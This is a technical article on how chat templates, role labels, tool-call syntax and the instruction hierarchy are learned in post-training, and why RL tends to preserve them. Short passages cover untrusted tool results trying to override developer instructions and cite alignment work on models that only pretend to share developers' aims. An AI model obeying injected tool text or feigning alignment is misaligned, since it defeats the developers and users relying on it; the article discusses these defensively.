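# Persistence of early formatting and role conventions in language-model post-training

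## Turns, roles and tool calls as things a model is trained on

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to hold conversations and, increasingly, to operate other software. Like every language model, it reads one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Messages and speakers exist in that sequence only by convention. The developer chooses how to mark the end of a message, how to label its source, whose instructions take priority in a conflict and how the model calls a tool, then trains the model on text that follows those choices. This happens at the start of post-training, the group of training stages that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and the later stages reuse the same conventions. How firmly the conventions hold through that later training, and how difficult they are to change, matters to anyone who moves a model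 to new software. It also matters for safety, because one of the conventions determines whether text from a web page can override the developer's instructions.

### One conversation in two templates

Before post-training, a model has almost no structure for turns, roles or tool calls. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that a base model has one token for the beginning of a text, one for its end and one for padding. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering.

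The developer writes a chat template, which turns a list of messages into the single string the model receives as input. For open models, this is usually a short program stored with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Lambert's example processes the messages in order and stops with an error if user and assistant messages do not alternate. It puts a start marker and the role's name before each message and an end marker after it. When a reply is due, it adds the start marker and role name of an assistant message, and the model continues from there.

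The markers are special tokens, which are reserved vocabulary items that ordinary text does not produce. If a user types the same characters, the software can encode them as plain text to prevent the user from forging a message boundary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with public weights, describes a tokenizer built by adding such markers to an existing vocabulary, for a total of 201,088 tokens. The role names ("system", "user") are often ordinary words that follow a marker.

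*ChatML vs Harmony* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows the same short exchange in two templates. A user asks for the weather in Tokyo, and the model looks it up. ChatML is the older template, and many open models use some version of it. The article uses the version from Qwen3, Alibaba's model family. Harmony is the format of gpt-oss. The table describes the two strings from top to bottom, with the markers explained in words.

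| Part of the string | ChatML (Qwen3) | Harmony (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool list | Start marker, "system", the tool's JSON description between tags, end marker | Start marker, "developer", message marker, the tool as a TypeScript-style type, end marker |
| Question | Start marker, "user", the question, end marker | Start marker, "user", message marker, the question, end marker |
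| Tool call | Start marker, "assistant", reasoning between tags, a sentence for the user, then the tool's name and arguments as JSON between tags, end marker | Start marker, "assistant", channel marker, "commentary", the tool's name as addressee, a marker announcing JSON, message marker, the arguments, call marker |
| Tool result | Start marker, "user", the data between tool-response tags, end marker | Start marker, the tool's own name with the assistant as addressee, channel marker, "commentary", message marker, the data, end marker |
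| Answer | Start marker, "assistant", the answer, end marker | Start marker, "assistant", channel marker, "final", message marker, the answer, return marker |

A role is a few tokens in one string, and the two templates give the same message different roles. Qwen3's template puts the weather data under "user", inside a pair of tags, while Harmony puts it under the name of the tool. A model that should trust its user more than a web page can tell the two apart by their role labels in Harmony, but has to rely on the tags in Qwen3's ChatML.

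Labels also change between the developer's code and the model's input. *Chat Templates*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, points out that a message that an application developer labels "system" reaches gpt-oss as a "developer" message. The real system message holds settings such as the date, the model's identity and the reasoning effort. Harmony also labels messages by "channel" to separate private reasoning, tool calls and the answer for the user.

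The exact string affects performance. OpenAI warns on its Harmony package page that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the format. *Chat Templates* reports that Llama-2, an older open model from Meta, scored 53.1% with its template and 46.29% without it. A model can often still make sense of a conversation in the wrong format, but less reliably.

### How training uses the string

Post-training, which follows pretraining, usually has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. According to Lambert, the model learns formatting in this step. The second is preference training, which moves the model towards answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate more highly. This step may use reinforcement learning (RL), with a learned score as the reward. The third is RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics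 and code.

The proportions vary a good deal between recipes. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert helped to write, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for the final RL. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, began with more than 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by large-scale RL. Its developers then returned to SFT with about 800,000 samples, many of them generated by the RL-trained model, and finished with more RL. Some recent recipes train several specialist models after a shared SFT stage and merge their skills into one final model. So "early" means before most of the RL, but developers often have a later SFT stage in which they could change a convention. They may not do so, because each stage normally takes its template from the one before.

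Within SFT, the model reads the whole conversation, but only part of it counts as a target. For a string of tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for tokens the assistant should write and 0 for all others. Setting those zeros is called loss masking. In a conversation with several turns, Lambert describes two common choices: count every assistant message, or count only the last one and treat the earlier ones as context. Tool use changes little here. Its training data, Lambert notes, looks like other post-training data plus a system prompt that lists the available tools.

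A masked token still has an effect because the model conditions on it when predicting later tokens. If the developer replaces "user" with "tool" in front of a message, the probability of every later token may change, and training adjusts how it changes. The mask removes only the training signal for predicting the masked token itself.

Models learn the basic format quickly. In an exercise from Lambert, readers fine-tune a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on a small set of human-written conversations. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers concisely and stops at the right token.

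### What the model reads and what it writes

The mask divides the conventions into two kinds, and the division matters for almost everything about revising them.

Input conventions are the ones that the developer's software writes, such as the markers around user messages, the position of the system prompt, and the format of the tool list and tool results. The model learns only how to react to them. If the developer changes the template, the old markers disappear from the input immediately, whatever the model has learned. The model then only has to be trained to react to the new ones.

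Output conventions are those the model writes itself: the token that ends its turn, the syntax of a tool call, and the tags or channel names around its reasoning. Editing the template is not enough to change them, because the model keeps assigning high probability to the old form until training lowers it. Until then, the surrounding software has to handle whatever the model produces. For example, the configuration first released with gpt-oss-120b omitted the call marker from the list of tokens that stop generation. A user reported in a Hugging Face discussion that the model wrote its tool call, received no answer because generation had not stopped, and became erratic.

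The model writes some markers that the template supplies elsewhere. When gpt-oss moves from reasoning to its answer, it writes the start marker and the word "assistant" itself. An OpenAI employee, correcting the company's own guide, explained in the same discussion that the model should end its final answer with the return marker, but the template should replace this with the ordinary end marker once the answer is part of the history. Tool calls keep their call marker in the history. A developer who wanted to fine-tune the model on long conversations therefore proposed counting only the last response in the loss, since all the earlier ones end in the "wrong" token, but complained that this wastes data.

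Tool names can likewise come from the input or from the model itself. The harness (the software that presents tools to the model and carries out its calls) declares them in the input, and the model copies them into its output. But the model can also produce names that were never declared. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, took 651 pieces of reasoning from the logs of coding agents and gave them to gpt-oss without declaring any tools. The model still called one particular tool to run shell commands in 4.8% of cases, and another to list a directory in 3.4%. When asked to explore a code repository, again with no tools declared, it called the directory tool 29.4% of the time. In public logs of the larger gpt-oss-120b, Mavrin found 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the harness had never defined.

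OpenAI has not published the training data, so the claim that these names come from training is an inference. Mavrin supports it by comparing the tool names the model uses in calls with those it gives when asked to list its tools. When asked for its repository tools, gpt-oss produced more than 170 names, most of them rarely, and many never appeared in an actual call. Four names appeared in both the lists and the calls often enough for Mavrin to count them as real. Nobody retrained the model in this work, so the result shows a default in the output but not whether that default would survive training against it.

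The same experiments contain an example of an input convention. When Mavrin declared the tools in the developer message, where OpenAI's guide puts them, the model did not call them reliably. It did call them reliably when the same text was in the system message instead.

### Whose instruction wins

The convention with the most at stake is the instruction hierarchy, the rule that decides which role's instruction wins when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a dataset from OpenAI for training the hierarchy with RL, credit the idea to a 2024 proposal that ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added the developer role, which gives the order

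system > developer > user > tool.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss ranks the assistant's own earlier messages below user messages and above tool results in priority. The system message carries the model provider's rules, and the developer message comes from the company that builds an application. Tool results count as untrusted because they can include web pages, which anyone can write.

Guo and colleagues define the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then

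Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If a user asks for an answer in French, that further narrows the set of acceptable responses, and the model should obey both instructions. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy both, so the model should disregard the user's request. Read literally, the formula would discard all of a role's instructions whenever they conflict, taken together, with those of a higher role. Guo and colleagues' accompanying explanation is less strict, saying that the model ignores the conflicting instructions and follows the compatible ones.

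A role label is part of the input format, and the model learns to obey instructions that appear under it. A developer can rename a role in an afternoon, but changing its rank relative to other roles means changing how the model treats any instruction that might appear under that label, including hostile ones.

### Path dependence

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the route it took and not only on the forces acting at the end. The idea became prominent in economics in the 1980s. Paul David's example was the QWERTY keyboard, which typists learned because the machines had it and manufacturers kept because typists knew it. W. Brian Arthur modelled the general mechanism, in which each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive, so small early accidents can decide which of two rivals takes the market. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that there was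 little evidence that another keyboard was better. People may keep a standard, including a chat format, because changing it is not worth the trouble, which is different from being trapped in a bad one.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, apply the term "path dependence" to training itself. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) considers whether training would produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, treating high and low path dependence as separate cases. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When sensitivity is high, a feature that forms early can make a rival feature unnecessary and so shape everything that follows. When it is low, later training produces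 much the same model regardless of the path taken, or a structure that develops late wipes out the earlier ones.

Hebbar and Hubinger treat path dependence as a cluster of separate properties that they suspect, but have not shown, go together. Several bear directly on conventions, including whether early interventions affect the final model and whether circuits, the internal mechanisms that carry out a task, survive once they have formed. They also describe how stability would look from outside. A weak push towards a different solution would fade as training continues, while a strong enough push would move the model to that solution and last. They take no position on whether path dependence is high or low in practice. Readers of the post disagreed about this, and one was ready to bet that most current architectures have almost none. A more useful reply proposed considering each training process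 separately, because some may be path dependent and others not.

Path dependence can be defined more narrowly for conventions. Training is path dependent if two models that receive identical later training still differ because their earlier training differed in order or content. Lock-in is a stronger condition, where changing a convention later is much harder than choosing a different one at the start.

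### Four meanings of "hard to revise"

People who call a convention hard to revise may have any of four situations in mind, and each calls for a different test.

A convention may persist because nothing in later training pushes against it. A grader that checks only the final number in a mathematics answer gives the model no reason to change the token that ends its turn, and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, may help preserve the convention. If so, the convention should last through any amount of ordinary training but change quickly once some examples or rewards favour an alternative. Such training is path dependent, because a model that began with another convention would have kept that one instead, but the convention is not locked in.

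Retraining may also take a lot of data or computing time, or weaken the model's other abilities. To show that, a researcher needs to train two models from the same base, one that switches from an old convention to a new one and one that learns the new one from the start. The researcher can then compare how many examples or how much computing time each needs to become equally reliable, and measure how much of its other ability the switching model loses. Measuring the switch alone is not enough, because a model that already handles one chat format may well learn a second faster than a base model learns its first, in which case the early choice has made revision easier.

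A third possibility is that a retrained model passes ordinary tests but retains some of the old convention. It might revert to the old tool syntax in very long conversations or under unusual prompts, or relearn it from a handful of examples far faster than a model that was never trained on it. Researchers might also detect the old syntax in the model's internal activity even when it doesn't appear in the output. Testing for any of these effects requires a comparison with a model that never had the old convention in post-training, because any model may have learned about popular templates from web pages during pretraining.

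Finally, the surrounding software may depend on the convention even if the model could learn a different one. This is the closest parallel to David's keyboard example. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *Chat Templates* described codebases built so thoroughly around chat messages that developers take a risk by ignoring them. Even the position of a setting can be expensive to work around. Harmony puts the reasoning effort at the top of the string, so a developer who changes it late in a 120,000-token conversation loses the stored computation for everything after it and pays full price to process that text again.

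The test for software dependence is to keep the weights fixed and change only the software. Mavrin came close to doing this. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming repairs, OpenAI had published a score of 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, while a public leaderboard with a generic harness showed 26%. Mavrin wrote a harness that uses Harmony directly and offers the tools the model tends to call. With this harness and no retraining, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4%, against a published 60.7%. However, the 26% and 60.4% scores come from models of different sizes, and the new harness changed both the message format and the tools, so it is still unknown how much of the gap is due to each change.

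## Theory: when later training leaves a convention in place

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well, so whether it changes a convention depends on whether responses in another format would score better and whether the model ever writes them. The derivation below covers both conditions for a choice between format A, which the model learned in SFT, and format B, an alternative it almost never writes.

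### Where training with a KL penalty ends up

Many RL recipes maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, measured from a frozen reference policy that is usually the SFT checkpoint. For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability of response y under the reference policy, π(y) its probability under the model in training, and R(y) its reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

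The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

R(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0,

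and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. So the new probability is the reference probability times an exponential of the reward. A second proof, in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so there is no other maximum.

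In a comparison of two formats, Z cancels. If every response in B scores Δ more than every response in A, then

odds of B after training = odds of B before training × exp(Δ/β).

Suppose B starts at a probability of 0.0001 and β is 0.05.

| Reward advantage of B (Δ) | Odds of B multiplied by | Probability of B at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | about 0.0007 |
| 0.46 | about 10,000 | about 50% |
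| 0.5 | about 22,000 | about 69% |
| 1 | about 485 million | 99.998% |

With no reward advantage, B keeps its reference probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that weakening the penalty does not change this. If two responses earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay at the reference values however small β becomes. A convention that does not affect the reward therefore persists by default. To make a rare but good response as probable as a common one, they add a bonus to its reward. In this example, the bonus needed is 0.46, as shown in the table.

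A large enough reward advantage overturns the convention despite the penalty. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version of this for groups of responses that training reinforces together. Once the reward gap divided by β passes a finite threshold, the best group receives nearly all the probability. In the example, B's probability reaches 99% when the gap is about 0.69.

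The result also depends on how often the developer replaces the reference policy. If each round of RL uses the previous round's model as its reference, the exponents add up. Five rounds with an advantage of 0.1 take B to the same 69% as one round with an advantage of 0.5. If the advantage is zero, B's percentage stays the same no matter how many rounds are run.

### Better answers and better formats

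The formula applies to individual responses, so applying it to a format's average score can give the wrong result. Suppose a grader checks only whether the answer is correct, and a model is right 60% of the time in format A and 90% of the time in format B. Putting B's average advantage of 0.3 into the formula would multiply its odds by about 400. But correct answers get the same reward in both formats, so their probabilities rise by the same factor. The correct multiplier is the average of exp(R/β) over B's responses divided by the same average over A's, which is 1.5. B's probability therefore rises from 0.0001 to only 0.00015. At the optimum, the model answers correctly almost every time but still almost always uses A, the old format.

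If the software around the model can read only B, however, every response in A scores zero. Even if only half of the responses in B are correct, the optimum puts more than 99.99% of the probability on B. RL that rewards only correct answers therefore does little to change a convention, but a grader that fails every response in the old format can change it almost completely, provided that the model sometimes writes the new format.

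### Training without a penalty

The convention may persist even in recipes that leave out the KL penalty. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct responses, which is the always-correct policy closest to the reference in KL divergence. According to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), RL on a model's own samples similarly tends to find, among the many ways to solve a new task, those closest to the starting model, even with no penalty. SFT can end up arbitrarily far from the starting model because its examples come from elsewhere.

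*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise concludes that RL resists forgetting because it trains on the model's own current samples, not because of the KL penalty. SFT on data generated once by the initial model did not give the same protection, but regenerating the data every epoch greatly reduced forgetting. This implies that setting the KL coefficient β to zero is not enough by itself to make a model drop its old format.

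The old format may even gain ground. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. Under gradient ascent on the expected reward, the relative probability of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an outcome's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose the outcomes are a correct answer in A, a correct answer in B and a wrong answer. The two correct answers have the same positive advantage, so the more common one pulls ahead. If overall accuracy rises from 50% to 99% and B is very rare throughout, B becomes about ten times rarer relative to A, although the reward never favoured A.

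A language model writes the format's tokens and the answer one after another, rather than having a separate score for each complete response. If the format comes first and the model is equally accurate in both formats, the expected gradient on the choice of format is zero and the drift disappears. Real models probably lie between this case and the one with separate scores, because the same weights produce both the format and the answer. Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, which is hard to accept, since a KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models RL with noisy rewards, finds that any penalty weight β above zero stops the probabilities from collapsing entirely onto one option, though that option can still end up with almost all the probability.

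### The sampling limit

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran to completion. But RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so a reward for using B has no effect until B appears, however large the reward is. Suppose each training step scores 2,048 responses. If the probability that a response uses B is 0.0001, B appears about once in five steps. If it is 0.00000001, B appears about once in 49,000 steps, and a run of 1,000 steps has only a 2% chance of producing it even once.

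The gradient shows the same limit. Let p be the probability of B, and let the model set it through a logit z, the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expected reward is p·R(B) + (1 − p)·R(A). Since the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), the expected policy gradient is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p) · Δ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two formats are equally likely and nearly zero when either is almost certain. It is about 0.0001, for example, when B has a probability of 0.0001. With the KL penalty, the gradient is p(1 − p) · [Δ − β(z − z_ref)], where z_ref is the logit of the reference policy. The bracketed term is zero at the optimum derived above, so the reward and penalty determine where training ends, and p(1 − p) determines how fast it gets there.

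When B starts with a low probability, that probability rises slowly at first and then suddenly. With Δ = 1, no penalty and a step size of 1, gradient ascent on z needs about 10,000 steps to raise it from 0.0001 to 0.5. The first half of those steps only doubles it to 0.0002. Starting from 0.00000001, gradient ascent would need about 100 million steps to reach 0.5.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for full language models. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most

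6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the response and γ measures how strongly the model's logits react to changes in its weights. If nearly all sampled responses earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is poor. They name attempts to reverse an existing behaviour as a case where this is likely. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of a whole batch, do not solve the problem, because prompts with varied rewards still dominate the batch. In tests with GPT-2 and T5, two older and much smaller models, three of seven datasets had many prompts with low rewards and almost no variation, and RL barely improved them.

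A format's markers are among the most predictable tokens a chat model writes, and the new format's probability could easily be far below 0.0001. Razin and colleagues consider near-certain outputs rare in language models, which may be true of whole responses but not of these markers.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the limit directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce one exact film quotation, rewarding only the complete string. Qwen2-7B started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing it. After 40 steps without visible progress, it learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size and generation, so the threshold between them is uncertain.

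Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that RL can work from a much lower starting point. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, then used RL to reward correct solutions to problems that combined them. Before RL, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. RL didn't help two of them, but it raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to a 48% success rate. According to its training logs, this was because it could already solve a few of the training problems. Before RL, it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. A rare behaviour can become common if training samples it a few times and each success helps with other prompts, so there is no single probability below which RL stops working.

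### Why supervised examples escape the limit

SFT does not wait for the model to write B, because the developer supplies the responses. The quantity to increase is log p, whose derivative is

d(log p)/dz = 1 − p.

When B is rare, this is close to its maximum of 1. In the two-format model with the same step size, SFT raises the probability of B from 0.0001 to one half in about 10 steps, while RL needed 10,000. Starting from 0.00000001, SFT takes about 19 steps and RL takes 100 million. The waiting time grows in proportion to 1/p for RL, but only with the logarithm of 1/p for SFT. These figures come from a model with one adjustable number, whereas a real model has to learn the new format's whole syntax. Still, the difference in scaling explains why a short SFT stage can make RL possible.

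In Qu's experiment, training on 100 worked examples of combined operations raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0% to 6.4%, and RL then raised it to 45%. With 300 examples, the model reached 75% before RL and 99% after. Razin and colleagues found that for some datasets, RL after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. A developer who wants to change an output convention through RL would do well to start with a few hundred examples in the new format.

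A more detailed reward can also get around the limit. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the output into the target, so near misses also received partial credit. When the rewards were detailed enough, RL taught behaviour that the starting model had almost no chance of producing. For a tool call, the equivalent would be partial credit for a correct opening tag or a valid argument name.

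The developer can also ask for the new format in the prompt. Huang and colleagues do this with solution methods in mathematics. They add a short prefix that names a method, sample responses with it, and exclude the prefix from the loss. A prompt that describes B could raise B's probability from one in 10,000 to a level where RL samples it often enough to reinforce it. But RL would then strengthen B when the description is present, and the model might still write A without it.

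### What coverage theory adds

Researchers call the probability that a model gives to good responses its coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model π̂ relative to a target distribution π as

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability, for a response y drawn from π, that π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N.

A low value is good because it means few of the target's responses are more than N times rarer under the model. If the target always writes B, and the model writes B with probability 0.0001 but otherwise answers identically, the ratio is 10,000 for every response. Cov_N is then 1 for every N up to 10,000 and 0 for larger N.

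Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the best. In the example, Best-of-N would need roughly 10,000 samples. For RL algorithms such as GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt, they report only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

Their main theorem shows that next-token prediction, the objective of both pretraining and SFT, gives a model good coverage of the training data's distribution. This guarantee does not worsen with response length the way bounds based on KL divergence do. The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit to the data.

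The guarantee covers only what the data contain. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rare outcome that may be missing from a finite dataset. If one response in 10,000 uses format B, a dataset of 5,000 examples has a 61% chance of containing none, and a model that matches observed frequencies will then give B a probability of zero. This is a tiny error in describing the data, but a total failure for a developer who later wants only B. Neural networks do not assign exact zeros, and a model may have seen B during pretraining, so in practice B gets a very small probability of unknown size.

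Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate what low coverage costs RL. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of α, a form of policy gradient can bring its error down to ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward evaluations, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here γ is a margin by which the correct token can beat the alternatives. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The 1/α term matches the slow start in the two-format example. For responses that the base model hardly covers at all, the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

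Rewarding each token as the model writes it can remove that exponential growth. If a tool call has ten unfamiliar tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, the whole call has a probability of one in ten billion, but with a grader that checks every token, the model needs only about ten attempts at each position. The proofs assume that the model's internal features are frozen, so only its last layer learns, and that each prompt has exactly one correct response. Tool calls come fairly close to meeting the second assumption because their syntax is rigid, but ordinary RL breaks the first because it also changes the features.

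### The order of SFT and RL

Developers often alternate supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a later stage may undo what an earlier one achieved. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (2026), Niu, Bai and colleagues prove a theorem for each order and conclude that the second stage always damages what the first achieved. Both theorems assume that the two stages draw their prompts from the same distribution.

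For RL after SFT, they assume that the SFT model matches its data exactly and that RL reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective. The SFT loss then rises by

C₁(β) = average over prompts of [ log Z − (average reward under the SFT model)/β ],

which is never negative. The result is correct but close to a truism: a model that already fits its data perfectly can only fit them worse if it changes. C₁ equals the KL divergence from the SFT model to the RL model, and it is zero when the reward is the same for every response to a given prompt.

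The theorem does not imply that RL erodes a convention. The SFT loss covers every token, so the increase can come entirely from the content of the answers while the format stays the same. In the two-format example, the part of the loss due to the choice of format does not change when Δ is 0 and rises by about 1.16 nats when Δ is 0.5.

For SFT after RL, Niu and colleagues assume that SFT moves the model by an amount between a minimum and a maximum, and that the reward falls in proportion to the distance from the RL model. Their argument depends mainly on the second assumption, which need not hold when RL used a KL penalty. In the example with an advantage of 0.5, penalised RL stops with B at 69%. SFT on good examples in B can then push it close to 100%, which raises the average reward.

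Their experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the loss on the SFT test set jumped immediately and eventually exceeded that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, accuracy fell to about 67%, slightly below the roughly 69% the model scored before any post-training. This fairly short SFT stage also disturbed the strict answer format that the grader had required during RL. The model sometimes wrote its labels in slightly different forms and lost the reward for correct answers, so Niu and colleagues had to loosen the grader for their evaluation.

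### From one prompt to others

The formula for the optimum treats every prompt separately. It gives the probability of B on a prompt that appears in training and says nothing about prompts that do not. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so an update on one changes the others. Huang and colleagues write the effect of a small update in terms of U, the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights. Training on response j with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η changes the log-probability of response i by about

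η · Aⱼ · (Uᵢ · Uⱼ).

If the product of two responses' gradients is positive, reinforcing one response also reinforces the other. Huang and colleagues compared correct solutions that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote to the same mathematics problem. They found that this positive coupling was much stronger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different ones. They did not examine formats.

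*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends this kind of analysis across prompts and splits the effect into two parts. The first depends on how similar the model's internal features are in the two contexts. If those features never point in opposing directions, this part of a positively rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token in every context. The condition is plausible, since Tomihari measured average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 in two models of about three billion parameters. This would help a common format reinforce itself across prompts, and help a new one spread once the model begins to sample it. The second part depends on how the features change. Tomihari argues that it accounts for most of the useful learning, but its direction has to be measured for each model.

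Qu's results are mixed on how well learning generalizes. After a handful of successes on training problems, Gemma solved about half of the test problems. However, models that had learned one of the two operations only from 300 combined examples could use it in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Similarly, a model might learn to write a new tool syntax reliably in the kinds of conversation used for training but return to the old syntax elsewhere.

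Input conventions depend even more on generalisation. The model does not have to produce the new role marker, but the sampling limit still applies to the correct response, such as ignoring a command inside a tool result. A new template also makes every conversation a prompt the model has not seen before. How much of its earlier behaviour carries over depends on how similarly the model represents the two templates, which none of these theorems predicts.

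## Experiments that run reinforcement learning on models with known formats

Researchers can tell whether RL preserves or replaces a format only if they know which formats the model learned beforehand. For most public models they have to guess, because developers seldom publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining models from scratch on public data in three recognisable answer formats. They then ran RL and counted how often each format appeared in the output.

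### Three answer formats in competition

The models had 150 million or one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues usually trained them on mathematical documents and code, plus up to three collections of problems with worked solutions. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions, each written as a Python function with the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions with code between a particular pair of tags. OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary prose. Each question was joined to its answer without a chat template. To classify an output, the researchers searched it for the function name or the tags, and counted it as prose if it had neither.

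The RL experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. The main algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the model. The KL coefficient (β in the previous section) was 0.001.

The 150M model that had seen all three collections switched almost completely to TinyGSM's format within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), and its largest gain in accuracy came at the same time. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 sampled answers rose by about five percentage points. However, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the 64 fell slightly towards the end of training, which suggests that the model had lost some useful variety in its answers.

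Other mixtures had different winners.

| Model | Worked solutions in pretraining | Before RL | Format that won under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM, four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM, eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150M | All three collections | All three formats present | TinyGSM |
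| 1B | All three collections | Prose the rarest, TinyGSM more accurate | Prose |

In the first row, TinyGSM started with less than half the other format's share but displaced it within one epoch. The penalised optimum alone would not predict such a complete change, because with a right-or-wrong reward and a small β, it multiplies the initial odds only by about the ratio of the two formats' accuracies. TinyGSM would have to be about 220 times as accurate as the other format to move the split from 28% against 62% to 99% against 1%.

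That calculation assumes that training can make answers in both formats almost always correct, which is unrealistic for a small model. If accuracy within each format instead stays fixed and only the choice of format can change, the exponential formula applies to average accuracy. A gap of three percentage points then multiplies the odds of choosing the more accurate format by about ten trillion when β is 0.001, but only by about 20 when β is 0.01. Real training lies between these two assumptions, but fixed accuracy is probably closer to what happens in the first epoch, when switching format is the quickest way to earn more reward.

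The measured effect of the penalty is consistent with this. When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the 150M model trained on all three formats still wrote mostly TinyGSM code but kept some answers in prose. Its single-answer accuracy was about the same, and the share of questions it solved at least once in 64 attempts no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as a coefficient of 0.001.

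### The same RL with a different winner

The second row of the table is harder to explain, because the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant during RL even though TinyGSM answers were still more accurate beforehand. Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data had also barely changed how often the model used each format before RL. The model ended up less accurate than the one in the first row, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of RL, although in most of their runs the format that was most accurate after pretraining did become dominant.

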